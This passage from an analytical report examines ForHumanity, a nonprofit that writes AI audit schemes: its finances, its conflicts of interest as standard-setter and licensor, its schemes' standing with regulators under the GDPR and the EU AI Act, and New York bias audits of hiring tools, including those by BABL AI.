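The US charity's 2024 tax return gives its income for that year and the four years before. The return is available on Siviq, a website that republishes the tax filings of American nonprofits.

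| Year | Gifts | Fees for courses, licences and other services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1,300 | $0 | $1,300 |
| 2021 | $13,450 | $17,000 | $30,450 |
| 2022 | $13,002 | $23,041 | $36,043 |
| 2023 | $70,000 | $25,124 | $95,124 |
| 2024 | $12,000 | $17,137 | $29,137 |

In 2024 ForHumanity spent $63,369, more than twice its income, and ended the year with $2,718. Carrier received $40,000 for a reported 60 hours a week, or about $13 an hour. The other four directors, Steve Banowit, Adam Leon Smith, Jacqueline Hughes and Enrico Panai, were unpaid and worked about four hours a week each.

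The return doesn't separate licence fees from course fees, but even if all $17,137 came from licences, the charity earned very little from other people's audits that year. The public version also omits donors' names, as US law allows, so outsiders can't tell whether any donor was also a licensee or a possible auditee.

PlainCharity's *ForHumanity Inc*, a listing based on US tax data, dates the ruling on the organisation's charitable status to April 2025, but ForHumanity was already calling itself a tax-exempt charity in 2021. The listing doesn't explain the difference, which may only reflect a renewed ruling.

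ForHumanity Europe is a French association under a 1901 law, the usual form for nonprofits in France. The manual introduces it alongside the US charity but doesn't explain how the two share money or decisions. On its 2024 return, the US charity reported no foreign office and no organisation under its control, which suggests that the French association is legally separate. French associations generally have to publish accounts only if they receive more than €153,000 a year in subsidies or donations. No accounts for ForHumanity Europe were found, so the finances of ForHumanity as a whole are unknown.

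### Who chooses the auditor?

The most serious objection to ForHumanity's arrangement is that the auditee picks and pays its auditor. Raji and colleagues found clear precedents in other fields for auditors compromised by "selection, payment, or employment by auditees". Financial audit has the same flaw. POGO, an American watchdog group, points out in *Accounting's Big Lie* that a company can also fire its auditor, and that big companies can pay their audit firms tens of millions of dollars a year.

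*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, an experiment on audits of suppliers' social responsibility, helps separate the effect of choosing an auditor from the effect of paying one. Auditors were more lenient when the supplier had both chosen and paid them, especially if the evidence against the supplier looked bad, but not when the supplier had only paid them. The lenient auditors were no more likely to believe that the supplier behaved well, so they seem to have been returning a favour.

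This is partly favourable to ForHumanity, because it suggests that auditees could keep paying if someone else chose the auditor. But a certification body that depends on a client's annual fee has a financial reason, as well as gratitude, to favour that client, so payment may matter more in a real market than it did in the experiment. Binary criteria limit such favours but don't rule them out.

Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) warned in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that organisations competing to train and certify AI auditors may cut quality to offer a faster and cheaper credential. They mentioned programmes from two other associations, and wanted governments to set minimum requirements. ForHumanity has no shareholders to push it in this direction, but it needs exam fees. The €120 price of a two-day foundations course could be seen as generous, or as an early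 step towards the faster, cheaper credentials they warned about.

ForHumanity also has a conflict of interest. In American accounting, one body writes the standards, state boards license accountants, and a public board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. ForHumanity does all three jobs itself and earns money from the people it supervises. If it found bad working papers at its largest licensee and revoked the licence, it would lose that firm's fees. When it requires a company to hold several certificates, it creates more work for its licensees and more income for itself. Carrier also decides appeals from certification bodies. The manual forbids conflicts of interest in appeals, but his pay comes from an organisation funded partly by fees.

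ForHumanity's first defence is that it is a nonprofit, independent of auditors and advisers. Its accounts show no sign that anyone is getting rich. But with $2,718 in the bank, it may find it harder to stand up to a paying licensee than a rich company would. The US audit inspectorate avoids this problem because the law requires listed companies and brokers to fund it through a levy.

ForHumanity also gives every licensee of the same type identical terms and refuses to negotiate. This is worthwhile because it stops a large firm from buying special treatment in its contract, but ForHumanity still has an interest in seeing all its licensees sell more audits.

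Outside accreditation is the best of the three replies, since a national accreditor could inspect both the certification bodies and ForHumanity without earning anything from ForHumanity's licences. It works only where an accreditor has taken on the job. The conflict of interest is small while the fees are small, but the fees could grow very quickly if Carrier gets the mandate he wants, so these roles should be separated before then.

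### A federal clearinghouse

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits, so AI companies would not choose their own auditors. Companies that opted in would pay fees to the clearinghouse, and the money would support the auditors.

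Industry would still pay, but a company would no longer hire the firm that judges it. If the experiment is a good guide, ending that hiring relationship is the right change. Accreditation would also move to a body that neither sells courses nor licenses criteria.

The weak point is that participation is voluntary. A developer that expected a bad verdict could stay out, and one that disliked its assigned auditor might leave, taking its fees with it. Garcia and Singh also expect more partisan influence on federal agencies after recent Supreme Court decisions, which is one reason they want private firms to do the auditing under government oversight. But that influence could also reach the clearinghouse if an administration pressured it over who audits whom.

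ForHumanity could adopt the idea without waiting for Congress. All its certification bodies sign the same licence, so it could add a clause under which an accreditor or a lottery assigns each auditee to one of them. Auditees would probably object, and a lottery would need enough licensed firms.

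## Which regulators and companies have accepted the schemes

ForHumanity can write certification schemes and submit them to any regulator without permission, but only a regulator can approve them, and a company must pay a licensed firm for an audit before it can get a certificate. ForHumanity has written many schemes and submitted several. Its own pages list no approval for its five main ones, and there is no sign of a certificate issued to a named company.

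| Scheme | Work began | Submitted to | Approval | Known certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | August 2020 | UK data protection regulator | None announced | None |
| UK Children's Code | March 2021 | UK data protection regulator | None announced | None |
| EU GDPR, for data controllers | August 2020 | European data protection authorities | None announced | None |
| EU AI Act, for providers and deployers | April 2021 | No approval procedure exists | Not applicable | None |
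| New York bias audit | 2020 | New York City Council | The law does not require any | None |

Some certificates may exist without outsiders knowing, since ForHumanity's manual does not provide for a public list. But a company that had paid for one would probably advertise it.

ForHumanity also lists schemes for privacy laws in California, Brazil, India, Bermuda and Dubai's financial centre, but doesn't say whether regulators there have received them.

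### Approval under the GDPR

Article 42 of the GDPR lets regulators approve certification criteria that private bodies have written. A national authority can approve them for its own country. If the scheme's owner wants a seal valid across the EU, the national authority forwards the criteria to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose members include the national authorities. Britain kept a similar arrangement after leaving the EU. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) approves the criteria and accredited firms apply them. Certificates last up to three years, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO to support GDPR certification schemes*.

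A company can use such a certificate as evidence that it complies with the law, but the certificate doesn't give it immunity. The EDPB's *Opinion 14/2026 on the Europrivacy certification criteria* (2026) stresses that certification is voluntary and doesn't reduce the company's duties or the regulators' powers. Approval would still be very valuable to ForHumanity, because a regulator would have confirmed that its criteria match the law.

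ForHumanity has submitted version 2.6 of its British scheme to the ICO. ForHumanity's page on the scheme, *UK GDPR*, gives the status as "in progress". The ICO's *Certification schemes register* has no ForHumanity scheme among its entries from A to O.

The ICO had approved four schemes by March 2023, when Biometric Update's *Fourth UK GDPR certification scheme covering work credentials approved* reported the fourth. All four are narrow. They cover wiping data from discarded computers, checking people's ages, designing online services for children, and handling trainees' data. ForHumanity's scheme would cover any system that uses personal data, in organisations of any size, so the ICO has much more to examine. The scheme may also change while the ICO examines it, because the ICO has been reviewing even its existing approvals since a new data law passed in June 2025.

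But a broad scheme can win approval in the EU. The European Center for Certification and Privacy wrote Europrivacy for companies in many sectors, and the EDPB approved it as a European seal on 10 October 2022. On 15 April 2026 the board approved a new version that also covers companies outside Europe if they serve or monitor people in Europe.

The last stage of that approval was quick. Luxembourg's authority submitted the new version on 29 January 2026, the file was complete on 31 March, and the board approved it about two weeks later. The board normally has eight weeks to decide once a file is complete, and can take six more. If ForHumanity's EU scheme is delayed, the delay is therefore probably at a national authority, or at ForHumanity itself while it makes changes. ForHumanity says it has submitted the scheme to "European Data Authorities", but doesn't name the authority or give the date.

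National authorities also ask the EDPB for an opinion before they approve a scheme for their own country. Its *Certification* page lists opinions on seven schemes between December 2024 and April 2026. The schemes' owners are in countries including France, Austria and Greece, and none of the schemes is ForHumanity's.

ForHumanity's extra requirements may be part of the difficulty. In 2022 the board declined to approve a set of Europrivacy checks for particular sectors and technologies, and Europrivacy's 2026 version dropped them. But the board accepted that Europrivacy makes every applicant appoint a data protection officer, even where the GDPR doesn't require one, so a scheme can ask for somewhat more than the law does. ForHumanity's ethics committee is a bigger addition, since the GDPR at least describes a data protection officer's job.

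### The rival Children's Code scheme

ForHumanity began work on its Children's Code scheme in March 2021. Its *Children's Code* page describes version 1.6 as "waiting for approval by ICO". The ICO approved a competing scheme on 13 July 2021, which its *Age Appropriate Design Certification Scheme (AADCS)* entry lists as owned by Age Check Certification Scheme Ltd, a company in Stockport.

Both schemes require a company to meet a second set of criteria. The ICO had approved the Stockport company's related age-check scheme by August 2021. ForHumanity requires its own UK GDPR certificate first, so even if the ICO approved the Children's Code scheme, a company would have to pass another scheme that is still in progress. An app maker that wants a certificate the ICO recognises therefore has good reason to choose the Stockport company.

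### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 42, so ForHumanity can't ask a regulator to approve its criteria under that law. Instead, the provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the act by completing a conformity assessment. Sometimes the assessment requires a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has authorised.

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) sets out when that is. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues work for Germany's national accreditation body but wrote the paper in their own names.

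- **Hiring, education, law enforcement and most other listed uses:** the provider assesses itself, and no notified body takes part.
- **Biometrics:** the provider may assess itself only if it fully applies official European standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
- **Products such as machinery, toys and medical devices:** the provider follows the procedure in the existing law on that product, and the assessor checks the AI requirements too.

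The EU agreed with Carrier that hiring software is high-risk, but it lets the makers do their own checks. This is a setback for his campaign for compulsory audits.

The official standards carry a legal effect called the presumption of conformity. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, regulators must initially presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission asks three recognised organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write these standards. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that the presumption applies only once the EU has published the standard in its Official Journal.

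ForHumanity's criteria can't have this effect, however good they are. The same is true of ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) notes that nobody intends to harmonise the standard under the act.

ForHumanity says that auditors and notified bodies can use its scheme "to confirm conformity with the act". A notified body could use the criteria as a checklist. But a ForHumanity certificate would not replace the provider's own assessment, and a biometrics company could not use one to avoid hiring a notified body. The certificate might reassure customers, and the minutes and logs that support it would help the company with its self-assessment.

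The official route shares a weakness with ForHumanity's. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the act for relying on private assessors who have contracts with the providers they assess.

Demand for the schemes will also come later than ForHumanity had reason to expect. The duties for hiring tools and other stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The duties for systems built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay gives the official drafters time to publish their standards. ForHumanity has longer to find customers, but it will probably have to compete with those standards when the duties start.

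### A place among the standard writers

ForHumanity also tries to influence the official standards, which CEN and CENELEC draft in a joint committee called JTC 21. The ETUC's December 2025 newsletter lists ForHumanity among the civil society groups at the committee's November meeting in Copenhagen, along with the children's charity 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. About 200 people had registered for the meeting.

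This gives ForHumanity real access, but it is weak evidence of influence, because national members vote on the drafts and ForHumanity has to persuade them. The newsletter doesn't list ForHumanity's proposals or show whether anyone adopted them. The committee has also struggled to agree, and its draft on quality management failed its vote in early 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. Measuring ForHumanity's influence would require comparing its comments with the final wording.

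### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 has created paid work for auditors certified by ForHumanity. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to hire or promote people in the city have needed an independent bias audit of it every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the software.

The audit centres on the impact ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the hiring tool selects 40 of the men and 30 of the women. The women's selection rate is 30% and the men's, the highest of any group, is 40%. The women's impact ratio is their rate divided by the highest rate:

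0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Brown (2026), in *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?*, points out that a lower ratio doesn't automatically mean an employer has broken the law. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but doesn't forbid a tool that scores 0.75.

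The law covers only race or ethnicity, sex, and combinations of the two. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, calls the audits "disparate impact" audits because they measure only one kind of bias against few groups. The audits don't have to test for bias by age or disability, so a tool could reject nearly everyone with a long career gap and still have a perfect ratio. The ratio also doesn't show whether a tool chooses well, since one that picked applicants at random would usually score close to 1.

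ForHumanity's criteria require more. The scheme on its *NYC Bias Audit* page covers data that can stand in for protected traits, and requires a company to analyse who could be harmed, how badly and how likely that is. It also requires committees, although a firm with fewer than 25 employees can give the committees' work to one person. This exception is sensible, but ForHumanity's general manual doesn't include it.

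ForHumanity submitted this scheme to the City Council, but the law requires neither the committees nor the wider analysis. It does require an independent auditor, which ForHumanity wanted. Many others wanted one too, and the idea was already familiar from accounting, so the requirement is only weak evidence that ForHumanity influenced the law.

### BABL AI, the most visible user

The best evidence that anyone uses ForHumanity's work comes from BABL AI, Shea Brown's firm. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) cited ForHumanity's definition of independence. According to later reports, the firm's lead auditors are FHCAs for the New York scheme and follow ForHumanity's code of ethics.

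One of these is BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2024) for Gem, a company whose language model scores CVs. In Gem's data, 46.5% of women and 50.2% of men scored above the median, an impact ratio of about 0.93. The ratio for Black applicants was 0.87. BABL AI passed Gem on bias testing, governance and risk assessment.

The report is candid about the limits of these figures:

- Gem ran the tests itself, and BABL AI checked its methods and records.
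- Gem tested the default settings, though recruiters can choose their own criteria and weights.
- About a quarter of the applicants had no recorded gender, so the gender figures left them out.
- Black women got no ratio of their own, because the 124 in the data made up less than 2% of the sample.
- Nobody tested the effect on nine other protected groups, including disabled people.

A pass under BABL AI's criteria also doesn't guarantee a ratio of at least 0.8. A company with a lower ratio has to justify it, so the tool that scored 0.75 could still pass if BABL AI accepted the explanation.

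Some of these criteria resemble ForHumanity's. The company should make a committee responsible for bias, though it may choose one person instead, and it must consider how the risks look to different groups of people. ForHumanity's ideas may well have shaped the criteria, since Brown helped write ForHumanity's New York scheme. But BABL AI wrote the criteria for these audits and issues the opinions in its own name, so a company that passes does not get a ForHumanity certificate.

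Brown had a role in the scheme and had written with Carrier about what counts as an audit, which makes BABL AI weaker evidence of outside acceptance. A large accounting firm with no such ties would be a more convincing customer.

BABL AI may also be relying less on ForHumanity. In his April 2026 article, Brown wrote that the firm's auditors qualify through its "own rigorous internal certification program" and apply proprietary criteria. He didn't mention ForHumanity. But Eightfold's *Responsible AI* (2026), about a June 2026 audit of the hiring company's AI interviewer, describes BABL AI's lead auditors as ForHumanity certified. The firm apparently still values the credential enough to show it to its clients' customers.

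It is unclear how strictly BABL AI separates advice from audits. In its case study for the British government's website, BABL AI says that it gives "guidance" to clients who aren't ready for an audit. This would break ForHumanity's rule if it includes helping clients fix their testing, but probably not if it only means explaining what evidence to bring.

Clients can also claim more than the auditor did. In July 2025, BABL AI audited an assessment made by Harver. The results were good, with an impact ratio of 0.99 for women across some 283,000 candidates. BABL AI said in its report that it did not certify the model as "bias-free". But pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a guide for candidates published with the report, says the audit's findings ensure "that our tools are fair and unbiased". A disabled candidate could not tell from that sentence that nobody had tested the tool's effect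 on disabled people.

### A mandate that few employers feel

The market for these audits is small. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit published under the New York law by early November 2024. They found 44 reports, and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies (around ten firms). According to *Local Law 144 statistics*, a page from AI Audits USA, a company in the audit business, a 2025 study attributed about 16% of published reports to BABL AI. This is probably the Gerchick study, in which case BABL AI produced about seven of the 44 reports.

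Weak enforcement is probably part of the reason. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's first two years of enforcing the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reported that the review called enforcement "ineffective". The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

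The city relied heavily on complaints but received only two, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. When the Comptroller's staff made twelve test calls, only three reached the right place. Applicants also can't easily complain about software if the employer never tells them it uses any.

Employers can often decide for themselves that the law doesn't apply to them. PwC's *Independent bias audit* (2026) gives the results for one of the accounting firm's own hiring tools, but PwC reserves the right to argue that the law doesn't cover the tool. BABL AI's reports on Gem and Harver also leave open whether the law applies.

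New York made audits compulsory, but most large employers still published none, which complicates Carrier's case for compulsory audits. Some may not use software that the law covers, but the Comptroller's findings suggest that others ignored the law, so an audit mandate also needs an inspector to look for companies that haven't been audited.

The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Brown says that large companies increasingly ask for an audit before they buy a hiring tool. Both changes would bring auditors more work, but employers could give it to any independent firm, because the law doesn't require a ForHumanity-certified auditor.
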